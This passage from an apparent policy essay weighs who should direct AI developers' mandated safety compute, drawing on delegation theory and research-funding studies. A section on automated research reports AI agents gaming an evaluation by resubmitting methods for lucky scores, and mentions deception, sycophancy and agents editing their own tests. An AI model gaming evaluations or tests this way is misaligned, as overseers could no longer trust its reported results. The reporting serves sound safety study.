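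The US National AI Research Resource pilot shows how a public body can give out donated computing. The National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024 with other federal agencies and private companies. The agencies contributed time on government-funded computers, and the companies offered cloud credits, access to models and other help. OpenAI, for example, offered up to $1 million in credits for research with its models on safety and the effects of AI on society.

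The pilot first invited proposals for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including ways to test models and make them easier to interpret. Researchers submitted short proposals naming the resources they wanted. Reviewers assessed them, and the program matched successful teams with suitable computers. It announced its first 35 projects in May 2024. This process let a company donate without choosing who benefited, a separation that the AI Futures Project's donation option lacks. But credits for a company's interface did not let researchers examine the model behind it, and the awards did not pay for staff.

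A lack of staff is a serious problem for a small nonprofit, which can't use cloud credits to hire engineers. The Alignment Project offers successful applicants a mix of cash, compute and expert advice. At its launch it had up to £5 million in cloud credits to give out, according to DIGIT. But it normally pays cash grants monthly in arrears, so a new group may need savings or another funder to get started.

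OpenAI's Safety Fellowship gives outside researchers stipends, model access and technical support from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). A similar package from an external grantmaker would support the same work without making researchers apply to the company they might criticize.

### How much grantmakers could handle

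Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. A quarter of that is $1.75 billion, roughly equal to all the external AI safety grants expected in 2026. The bulletin's estimates for 11 safety funders that year add up to about $1.8 billion.

The total for grants is rough. The bulletin describes many of its figures as best guesses and counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another. It also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, some of which will go to subjects such as young people's use of AI. It leaves out the Alignment Project, but adding the project's full £27 million (about $36 million) would make little difference to the total.

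OpenAI's compute spending has almost certainly grown since 2024. If it has quadrupled, an assumption chosen for illustration, a quarter of it would now be $7 billion, nearly four times all the grants. Even a 5 percent pilot at OpenAI alone would be worth $1.4 billion. These figures value donated compute at what the developer pays for it.

Grantmakers could not direct $7 billion well with their present staff. According to the bulletin, Coefficient has 70 people working on AI safety, or about $14 million in expected grants per person. At that rate, another $7 billion would require about 490 more people, and Coefficient already says staff time is the main limit on its work. Regranting alone would not solve the problem, because it would take 35,000 regrantors with budgets of $200,000 each.

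Compute is easier to use up than cash, because a single experiment on a large model can consume a lot of it. But someone has to run the experiment, and many of the engineers with the right experience work for developers. Coefficient says there are already more promising projects than people to work on them. A grantmaker that had to give away far more compute than its researchers could use well might favor compute-heavy experiments over good ones.

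A tenth of the pilot's safety share would be a more sensible start. For the developer in this example, that is compute worth $140 million, slightly less than Coefficient gave to Resolution alone. For a developer with 1,000 units and a 5 percent floor, it is 5 of the 50 safety units. External funding can grow quickly from there, since Coefficient's commitments more than doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026.

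The law should also cap donations at first. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a developer could apparently donate its entire safety share. If three developers of this size did so during a 5 percent pilot, outside groups would receive compute worth $4.2 billion a year, more than twice the value of all the grants they get now. These groups would also need money to hire people to use the compute. If developers had to provide a third of the initial $140 million in cash, the resulting $47 million or so could pay roughly 90 researchers $500,000 each for a year.

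## Whether outsiders know enough to choose well

A grantmaker, regulator or panel would usually have to choose projects without knowing what is wrong with the developers' unreleased models. Closer access to the models would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The developer knows much more but has its own reasons for preferring some projects. So the choice of director depends partly on whether the outsider's ignorance or the developer's bias does more harm.

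Bengt Holmström introduced economists' standard model of this trade-off in 1984. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out its usual form, in which neither side pays the other.

### Ignorance against bias

Imagine the possible safety projects on a line from 0 to 1. Research that would help every developer is at 0, and work on the developer's own next product is at 1. The best project for the public could be anywhere on the line, depending on the state of the models. If the next model has a dangerous fault, the best project is probably close to 1. The developer knows where the best project is, but the regulator knows only that every point is equally likely.

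The public's loss is the squared distance between the chosen project and the best one. A distance of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, and doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

A regulator choosing alone should pick the midpoint, 0.5. Its average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

A developer choosing freely picks a point that is too close to its own product by some amount b, its bias. If b is 0.2 and the best project is at 0.3, the developer picks 0.5. It misses by b every time, so its loss is b², which is smaller than the ignorant regulator's loss as long as b is below about 0.29. The public therefore does better with the developer even if its bias is as large as a quarter of the whole line.

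The regulator can improve on both results by forbidding projects above a limit, ideally 1 − b, and letting the developer choose among the rest. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed that this is the best rule without randomness, and Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues later proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that adding randomness can't improve it.

With a bias of 0.2, the limit is 0.8. If the best project is at 0.3, the developer still picks 0.5, so the limit makes no difference. If the best project is at 0.9, the developer would prefer 1.1, which is work so closely tied to its product that it is never the best use of the safety share. The limit restricts the developer to 0.8, which is 0.1 away from the best project instead of 0.2.

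The developer gets its way whenever the best project is below 1 − 2b, and the loss there is still b². In the remaining cases, which make up 2b of the line, it picks the limit and loses b²/3 on average. The overall loss is

(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³.

The limit reduces the loss from 0.040 to 0.029 when the bias is 0.2, and from 0.160 to 0.075 when it is 0.4. In the second case, a developer that would have chosen much worse than the regulator now chooses slightly better. This advantage disappears when the bias reaches 0.5, because the limit is then also 0.5 and the developer always picks it, as the regulator would have done.

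A regulator could also keep the decision and ask the developer for advice. But the developer would exaggerate and the regulator would discount what it heard, so some of the information would be lost. Goltsman and colleagues calculated that if a neutral mediator passes the advice on in the best possible way, the average loss is b(1 − b)/3 for a bias b of up to 0.5.

| Developer's bias | Regulator chooses alone | Regulator chooses with the best possible advice | Developer chooses freely | Developer chooses below the limit |
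|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Until the bias reaches 0.25, even a completely free developer does better than a regulator with the best possible advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly found that when communication is direct, handing over the decision is better than asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the uncertainty. This counts against a rule that only requires developers to be consulted.

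Dessein also found that a party that keeps a veto is usually worse off for it, unless the conflict is extreme. Unlike the limit in the table, a veto is used after the regulator has seen the proposal. A developer that fears a veto may propose a project it expects to get through, even if it knows of a better one. But Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argued that Dessein's result does not hold in a reasonable model of delegation and veto. So the theory does not settle whether a regulator should be able to reject individual projects.

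### What the numbers leave out

To calculate the limit, the regulator must know the developer's bias. Suppose it thinks the bias is 0.2 and sets the limit at 0.8, but the bias is actually 0.4. The average loss is then 0.088, slightly worse than if the regulator had picked the midpoint itself. If it makes the opposite mistake and sets a limit of 0.6 for a developer whose bias is 0.2, the average loss is 0.040, the same as with no limit.

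Nobody has measured a developer's bias, and it probably changes. A company about to release a model may want to spend almost everything on that model, then be more patient a year later. In Holmström's model, the bias is fixed and both sides know it.

The regulator also has to recognize forbidden projects, which the AI Futures Project expects to be hard. If a developer with a bias of 0.4 could evade the limit half the time by describing its projects cleverly, the average loss would be about 0.117. The regulator would then do better to choose alone, even if it knew nothing.

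Real developers don't know exactly which project is best either. If a developer with a bias of 0.2 also makes honest errors, typically of about 0.2 in either direction, its loss with no limit doubles to 0.08, almost as high as the regulator's 0.083.

In theory, a director with less expertise can sometimes serve the public better. Anesi and Seidmann compared an expert with an "amateur" who has the same bias but can't tell some situations apart. They found that for every intermediate level of bias, some amateur serves the deciding party better than the expert does. A biased expert can use fine distinctions to get more of what it wants. The result depends on which situations the amateur can't tell apart, so it hardly justifies choosing directors for their ignorance. But it does mean that a developer's superior knowledge is not enough reason by itself to let it direct the research.

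The most important assumption here is that outsiders know nothing about where the best project is. Scientists who follow the published research and have read the incident reports should know something. If a panel could always tell which half of the line contained the best project, it could pick the middle of that half and lose only 0.021 on average. A developer with a bias of 0.2 loses more than that under a well-chosen limit. If the panel were right about the half only three times out of four, it should choose closer to the midpoint of the whole line, and its average loss would be 0.068. The case for outside directors therefore depends a good deal on how accurate they are.

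### Formal and real authority

Outsiders can also learn more if they put in the effort. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model a boss and a subordinate who both have to work for their information. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The subordinate has real authority when the boss hasn't had time to study the options, because the boss will then usually approve the subordinate's proposal rather than blindly pick something that could be worse.

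Suppose a regulator has the right to choose every project but has studied the options well enough to do so only 20 percent of the time. The developer knows its options 90 percent of the time. A project the regulator picks is worth 1 to the public, while the developer's favorite is worth 0.6 on average. The regulator makes its own choice in 20 percent of cases and approves the developer's favorite in 72 percent, so the developer effectively directs most of the research. In the other 8 percent, neither has found a project worth doing. The average value is 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.6, or about 0.63.

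With more staff, the regulator might know enough 60 percent of the time. If the developer kept looking for projects as hard as before, the average value would rise to about 0.82. But Aghion and Tirole point out that people who expect to be overruled have less reason to look. If the developer therefore found good options only half the time, the value would be 0.72. Before counting their salaries, the extra staff still help in this example, but less than half as much.

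Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate. An AI regulator would face both, because its staff would be small and research priorities can change within weeks. If it had to approve every project, it would probably approve most of what developers sent it.

Having the power to decide can also make it harder to get information. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's may reveal less, for fear of how the boss will use the information. A developer might therefore be more open with a grantmaker, which can't block its next model, than with a regulator that can. The law could require disclosure, but someone would still have to know what to ask for.

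### How well reviewers pick research

Most of the evidence on outside selectors comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research that panels of outside scientists have scored, and it records what the researchers later publish. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, used these records to study more than 130,000 grants from 1980 to 2008. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer follow-up patents.

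The relationship remained after Li and Agha accounted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, institutions and career stages. So the reviewers seem to have done more than favor famous scientists, and to have seen something in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

The following year, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent. Within that group, the scores explained only about 1 percent of the differences in productivity. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, the panels could identify the top 2 percent but gave almost no useful information about the rest. Even their success with the top 2 percent could partly reflect the extra attention that already prominent scientists receive.

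This is a problem because funders usually have to set the cutoff somewhere in the best 10 to 20 percent of proposals. The review put the scores' accuracy within the best 20 percent at 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roughly, a grant that turned out well had a better score than one that didn't 54 percent of the time. A panel that could place the best AI project in the correct half of the line 54 percent of the time would reduce the regulator's loss of 0.083 by less than 0.001. The two kinds of accuracy are not quite the same, but the comparison suggests that such scores would help very little.

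However, grants that won funding are a poor test of the reviewers, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) showed that funded grants' scores cover a narrow range, and that the few with worse scores are not typical of other applications with those scores, because staff had some reason to pick them. The NIH also negotiates with applicants to fix problems that reviewers found, so the project that gets done may be better than the one the panel scored. Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH center that organizes the reviews, so they had an interest in defending them, but their objection is sound.

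Another way to test reviewers is to see whether they agree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers had to distinguish among good proposals, which is the hardest part of the job.

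Reviewers for other funders have agreed more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, studies found agreement of 0.18 to 0.37 among reviewers at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 among those at the Austrian Science Fund, according to *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework* reported very high agreement among experts who assessed proposals for a European program, usually in groups of three. Strong competition and generally good proposals may have made their task easier. That explanation is a little hard to reconcile with Pier's result, where the proposals were also good but the reviewers showed no agreement.

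Choosing reviewers more carefully might not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They considered the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and features of the applications. Several of these made a measurable difference, but usually a small one.

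In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*), and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. If each committee accepted 25 papers out of 100, they would both accept 12 or 13 of the same papers, compared with about 6 if they chose at random. The reviewers clearly did better than chance, but a paper near the cutoff needed luck. They were also judging finished papers, whereas a safety panel would have to judge plans.

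Reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at identifying the best ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on whether poor applications deserved funding 81 to 82 percent of the time, but agreed on the best ones only 33 to 35 percent of the time. Greater expertise made no difference. Part of the gap arises because the poor category covered a much wider range of scores. Still, the finding suggests that outsiders can be more useful for ruling out projects than for ranking good ones. That suits a rule like the limit in the delegation model, though spotting a weak proposal is a different skill from spotting one that mainly serves the developer's product.

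In *Research Funding* (2016), Fang and Casadevall argued for a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the good ones are chosen at random. An AI safety panel with 100 proposals and enough compute for 20 could fund the two or three that everyone admired, reject perhaps 50, and draw lots among the rest. This would save a lot of reviewing time and probably lose little accuracy.

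None of this shows that developers choose better. No one outside OpenAI appears to have checked whether the projects that Mark Chen ranked highly did better than the others. NIH panels look bad partly because the NIH kept records that let people test the panels' choices. Managers at a developer have newer results, so they may well choose better than a panel. If a safety share required developers to record their rankings in advance and let auditors compare them with the results, it could help show whether they do.

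Citations are also a doubtful measure of the value of safety research. A paper showing that a popular safeguard is useless might attract hundreds of citations, but so might a paper on a fashionable method that never worked outside the laboratory. A funder that judged its panel by citations would learn whether the panel could predict what would interest other researchers.

### When AI agents do the research

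AI agents are starting to take over parts of research, which could change what a director needs to know. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe a study from Anthropic and its fellows program in which agents looked for ways to repair faulty models. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on small public models and shared what they found.

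People had already made the most important choices. They wrote the rules and picked the tests and the ten kinds of failure, which included deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each failure had three to five tests that the agents tried to improve on, plus one they never saw. A method scored zero if it failed to improve on any one of the visible tests, and it didn't count if it noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. When the agents worked toward only one test, their repairs did not carry over to other situations.

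Within those limits the agents did very well. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the result on the hidden test. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

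In 30 runs where agents started from a human idea, they did about as well as in 30 runs without one. So a director may not need to be good at suggesting methods for problems like these. But every run began with a failure that people had chosen and knew how to measure, so the comparison can't show whether agents would choose the right problems.

The work is also cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that trained the models, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. One researcher's idea cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour for eight hours. If searching for methods becomes this cheap, directors will have influence mostly by choosing which failures the agents work on and which tests count as success. Outsiders can do much of that without seeing a developer's secrets, since most of these tests were already public.

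Outsiders would have more trouble with failures that nobody has described yet. Chen and colleagues list such failures as a weakness of their approach, because agents need an existing score to improve. The first people to see a new failure are usually the developer's own staff. Developers also still have better material. In a smaller trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, which no outside researcher could normally have obtained. The agent's best version scored 65 percent on an automated behavior test, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

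Agents do much worse when nobody has defined success for them. Kirgis and colleagues took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

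Much of the trouble came from poor decisions about what to do next. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed their approach. When automated reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A director makes the same kinds of decisions, such as when to stop a project or give it more compute.

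Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A repeat of one experiment with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. For now, developers do not claim to have handed over these decisions. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, it wrote in *Research acceleration* that people still set its research priorities.

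Agents may eventually help set priorities too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, and sometimes beat human experts. A panel could use such a system as easily as a developer could. But the system would share the main weakness of the Anthropic study, because it can predict success only where a test already exists.

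Someone also has to judge the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone, because parts of the research are hard for people to check. A developer might then release a dangerous model, sincerely believing it was safe. In the Anthropic study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but nobody knows how many errors it missed. Most of the cheating was agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck.

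Automation could reduce the developer's advantage in knowledge. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. An outsider with those logs might learn more about an experiment than a visitor to a human laboratory would. The developer's researchers could also lose their detailed understanding of the systems as they do less of the work. But agents can produce far more experiments than anyone has time to read, and a small outside body would be overwhelmed sooner than a large company.

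The developer would still be the first to see new kinds of failure, but others might be able to study those failures without the developer sharing its models. Chen and colleagues propose building a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. If the tool worked, a developer could send the transcripts to a panel or grantmaker, which could pay for agents to look for repairs on public models. The developer would then need to check only the most promising repairs on its own model.

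## Whether research does better when researchers choose the topic

Reviewers, managers and AI agents can choose only among the ideas that reach them, and whoever sets the topic largely decides which ideas those are. The funder sets the topic in directed research, while researchers propose their own in investigator-initiated research. Economists have compared the two in medicine, defense and energy. Research on loosely defined topics has mostly done better than research on tightly defined ones, but in several of the comparisons the programs also differed in how long funding lasted or what happened to people whose projects failed.

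### Polanyi's puzzle and Rothschild's customer

The best-known argument for free choice comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he imagined several helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few pieces will fit together. They do much better working in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it allows. A supervisor who gave all the orders would limit the group to what one person could see. Polanyi thought scientists coordinate the same way, by reading each other's published results.

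Polanyi also thought that nobody could aim science at practical benefits. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC program and could not name a single technical use for the theory of relativity, which Einstein had published forty years earlier.

The atomic bomb is an awkward example for Polanyi, because a huge directed program built it in about three years once physicists understood nuclear fission. He did accept that scientists may work on public tasks in an emergency. His argument also excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories, where most research under a safety share would take place.

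Polanyi's other evidence came from a committee he served on. In 1945 the British body that funded universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The committee's call for a strong school of analytical chemistry never reached him at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. He concluded that a central authority can't improve on what scientists do spontaneously. But the committees could only make recommendations, so the episode is weak evidence about a director who controls the compute.

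Polanyi thought grants should go to the people and subjects that other scientists found most promising, rather than to whatever each scientist liked. An independent panel that invites any proposal is therefore probably closest to his view. He would have had more trouble with AI developers, whose researchers often can't see each other's work. Requiring developers to publish their safety research would help, whoever chose the topics. The philosopher Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but thinks his main conclusions need moderating.

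Lord Rothschild, a zoologist who had run research at the oil company Shell, took the other side in a 1971 report to the British government. He wanted applied research to have a customer who says what is needed and pays a contractor to do it (The Spectator, 1971). According to Parker's *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D* (2016), he proposed moving money for applied science from the research councils, which scientists largely ran, to government departments. Each department would have a chief scientist as its customer. Contractors could add about 10 percent to their bills for research of their own choosing.

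Rothschild left basic research to the scientists, so he and Polanyi disagreed mainly about how much research counts as applied. In a House of Lords debate in February 1972, one speaker thought it would be difficult to set precise percentages for any of the councils, according to Hansard's *Government research and development*. The government went ahead anyway, and in July 1974 a minister told Parliament that all government-commissioned applied research followed the customer principle (Hansard (1974)).

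The customer-contractor arrangement did not last in medicine. The health department had given up its role as customer for biomedical research by 1981, the end of the decade covered by *Rothschild reversed*, a history of the reforms that began in 1971. One common explanation is that the department had too few people who could judge what research to order, so it had to rely on its contractor, the Medical Research Council. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the department had formal authority, but much of the real authority stayed with the council.

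### When direction is worth its cost

In *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2008), Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein model a line of research that needs several successful steps before anyone can use it. At each step, only one approach leads toward a usable result.

A researcher who is free to choose takes the useful approach with probability α, because it happens to interest her. A director can insist on the useful approach, but has to pay her an extra amount z to accept it when she would prefer something else. Let p be the chance that the step succeeds and V the value of completing it. Direction then adds (1 − α)pV in expected value and costs (1 − α)z in extra pay, so it is worthwhile when

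pV > z.

Suppose p is 10 percent and z is $50,000. Early in the research, V might be only $200,000, because many later steps could still fail. Direction is worth $20,000 whenever it changes the researcher's approach, which is less than the $50,000 it costs. One step away from a usable result, V might be $2 million, and direction is worth $200,000. So researchers should be free to choose their approach at the start and take more direction as the work gets closer to use.

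In safety research, V could be enormous even at an early step, but this favors direction only if the director chooses better than the researchers would. The model assumes the director knows which approach is useful. If the director finds it only with probability q, direction adds (q − α)pV before subtracting the extra pay. If researchers would choose the useful approach 40 percent of the time and the director would find it 30 percent of the time, the researchers do better alone, and a larger V increases the loss from direction.

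### Long appointments for biomedical scientists

The study most often cited in favor of letting researchers choose their topics is about the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity that employs leading biomedical scientists at their own universities. The institute appoints scientists for about five years instead of funding projects. The first review is fairly lenient, and scientists who lose the appointment get time to wind down their work. A standard NIH grant usually lasts three to five years, pays for a project with stated aims, and is hard to renew without results.

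Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared how the work of two groups of scientists changed over time. One group was 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in the mid-1990s. The other was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who mostly relied on NIH grants, with more weight given to those who most resembled the institute's scientists. The appointments increased the number of papers by about 39 percent and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1 percent. The institute's scientists also had more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than any they had published before their appointment. One would expect this pattern if they were taking more risks.

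The institute may have spotted scientists who were about to do their best work anyway, which no weighting can fully rule out. It also gave them more money. The bigger problem for this question is that both groups had proposed their own topics, since standard NIH grants are investigator-initiated too, although the institute's scientists had more freedom to change theirs later. The study is therefore better evidence for long-term funding and tolerance of failure than for letting researchers set the agenda.

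A laboratory experiment by Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), isolates the effect of how failure is treated. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could make small changes to the previous manager's reasonably profitable strategy or try new locations and recipes, including one combination that was much better. Some received a share of the profits from every round, some a fixed wage, and some a share of the profits from the last ten rounds only. By the end, about 80 percent of those paid only for the last ten rounds had found the best location, compared with 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 40 percent of those who shared in every round's profits.

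Everyone in the experiment had the same freedom to choose, so the difference came from how they were paid. The experiment was short, and running a lemonade stand is very different from doing research. Still, the result suggests that a developer could let its safety team choose any topic and still get timid research if the team had to justify its compute every quarter, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

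### The Air Force's open competitions

The US Air Force has provided the cleanest test of topic choice. For decades it offered small businesses grants to develop technology it specified, such as a durable replacement for the silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it began running open competitions alongside these, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Both kinds of proposal went through the same review process, sometimes with the same reviewers.

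In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), Howell, Rathje and colleagues studied 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant. Three evaluators independently scored each proposal, and the money available determined the cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so a later difference in what they do is probably an effect of the grant.

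Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of later getting an ordinary defense contract by 11.4 percentage points. About 17 percent of all the companies in the sample got such a contract, which Howell and colleagues treat as a sign that the military has adopted the company's technology. Winning an open competition also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by about 9. Winning a competition on a specified topic improved none of these outcomes. It appeared only to make companies more likely to win further grants from the same program, though the evidence for this was weaker.

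Grants on specified topics should have had an advantage, because they were about $150,000 over nine months, while the open grants were about $50,000 over three.

The open competitions also attracted younger companies from places like Silicon Valley, which might explain the competitions' success. Howell and colleagues checked this by looking at 507 companies that had applied for a specified topic before entering an open competition. Winning the open grant still made these companies about 15 percentage points more likely to get a defense contract. The researchers also used software to measure how much the proposals on each specified topic differed. Winning led to more and better patents when the topic had drawn varied proposals, and the narrowest topics seemed to reduce patenting. In a worst-case calculation, unobserved differences between the companies could account for about half of the advantage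 in defense contracts and venture capital.

The estimates are also imprecise, and a later contract may not be for the technology that the grant paid for. But the findings are consistent enough to count against very narrow topics.

These findings are weaker evidence against a government agenda. An earlier study by Howell found that the Department of Energy's grants to small businesses had large benefits, although the department chose the topics. Those topics were broad areas such as geothermal energy. Even in the open competitions, where the Air Force didn't set the agenda, its evaluators still selected the projects, and applicants had to show that their technology could be useful to it.

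An AI safety director could make a call for research more or less specific. A narrow call might ask for a monitor that flags coding agents when they try to edit their own tests. A broader one might ask for ways to detect models that hide their goals, and a fully open one would accept anything that might reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Judging by the Air Force's experience, the director should avoid the narrow call unless they already know they need exactly that monitor.

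Fully open calls can also burden the agencies that run them, which Howell and colleagues did not measure. In 2022 Congress required every defense agency with a small-business program to run at least one open competition a year. *DOD's SBIR/STTR Processes* (National Academies, 2026) draws on interviews with the people who run these programs. The Air Force reported large benefits, but some smaller agencies received more proposals than they could review, including many they could not use. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, wanted to narrow its open topics to reduce the number of proposals. But the small agency for chemical and biological defense got 12 to 30 proposals, about as many as usual, and ran two open competitions in 2024.

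Interviews with program managers are better evidence about workload than about the value of the research. But workload would matter to a new AI panel with few staff, and the broad call might suit it better than the open one.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A director who names a neglected topic still has to persuade someone to work on it. The NIH does this through calls for proposals on a particular disease, method or population. Such calls have become more common, but funders had mostly assumed that scientists would adjust their work to fit, according to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019).

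Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, tested that assumption with more than 400 such calls from 2006 to 2009. He looked at how similar each call was to each scientist's published work, who applied, and how much money was on offer. A chart from the American Economic Association shows that scientists were much more likely to apply when a call was close to their existing work. It took a lot of extra money to get them to work on something even slightly different.

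In a draft of the paper, getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, a fairly small difference in practice, took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). That implies an increase from about $330,000 a year to $1.3 million. If the same ratio held for compute, a director who could normally attract a team with 10 units would have to offer 40 to get it to move to a neighboring problem.

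In the draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research still looked about equal. In the published version, Myers concluded that the extra cost of directed research may be more than offset, because more productive scientists apply for the targeted grants. Some of the benefit therefore came from who applied, and a funder might have got it by offering equally large grants without specifying a topic.

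The four-to-one ratio may be too high for AI. A biologist who changes topic may need new animals, equipment and staff, whereas an AI researcher can often reuse the same models and code. Compute is so scarce among outside safety researchers that an offer of 10 units might be enough to attract good people from nearby fields. But the finding that scientists mostly answer calls close to their own work probably applies to AI too. If hardly anyone works on a problem, one call for proposals is unlikely to change that, and the director may need to fund training or offer support for several years.

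An applied topic does not guarantee an applied result either. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat linked more than 365,000 NIH grants from 27 years to later patents. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30 percent produced a paper that a patent later cited. Applied grants were no more likely than basic ones to lead to research that patents cited. This comparison only partly tests who should choose the topic, since scientists often propose applied projects on their own. A patent may also cite research more because a lawyer was cautious than because the invention drew on it.

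A later study by the same three economists and Joshua Graff Zivin found that roughly half of the private patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. An auditor of a safety share who checked only whether a project solved the problem in its proposal could therefore miss much of the project's value.

### Managers who can stop projects

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for risky energy research, directs researchers but leaves them a good deal of freedom, an approach it copied from DARPA. A program director, usually a scientist or engineer on a contract of about three years, picks a technical goal and invites researchers to propose ways of reaching it. The director selects projects with advice from outside reviewers, checks their progress every quarter, and can change their budgets or end them.

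Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied how these directors use their discretion. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2017), they found that directors preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A panel that averaged the scores would have rejected some of these proposals. In *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), they used the agency's internal records to show that directors often revised milestones, budgets and deadlines, and that they responded to signs of poor progress.

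Neither paper shows that the research was better than what a panel would have chosen, because no panel ran a comparable energy program at the same time. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups Funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (2020), by Goldstein and other colleagues, comes closer by comparing startups in the agency's first group of awards with similar clean-energy startups. The funded startups later patented at about twice the rate of the others but had no clear advantage in raising money or surviving as businesses. The group was small, and the agency may have picked companies that were already inventive.

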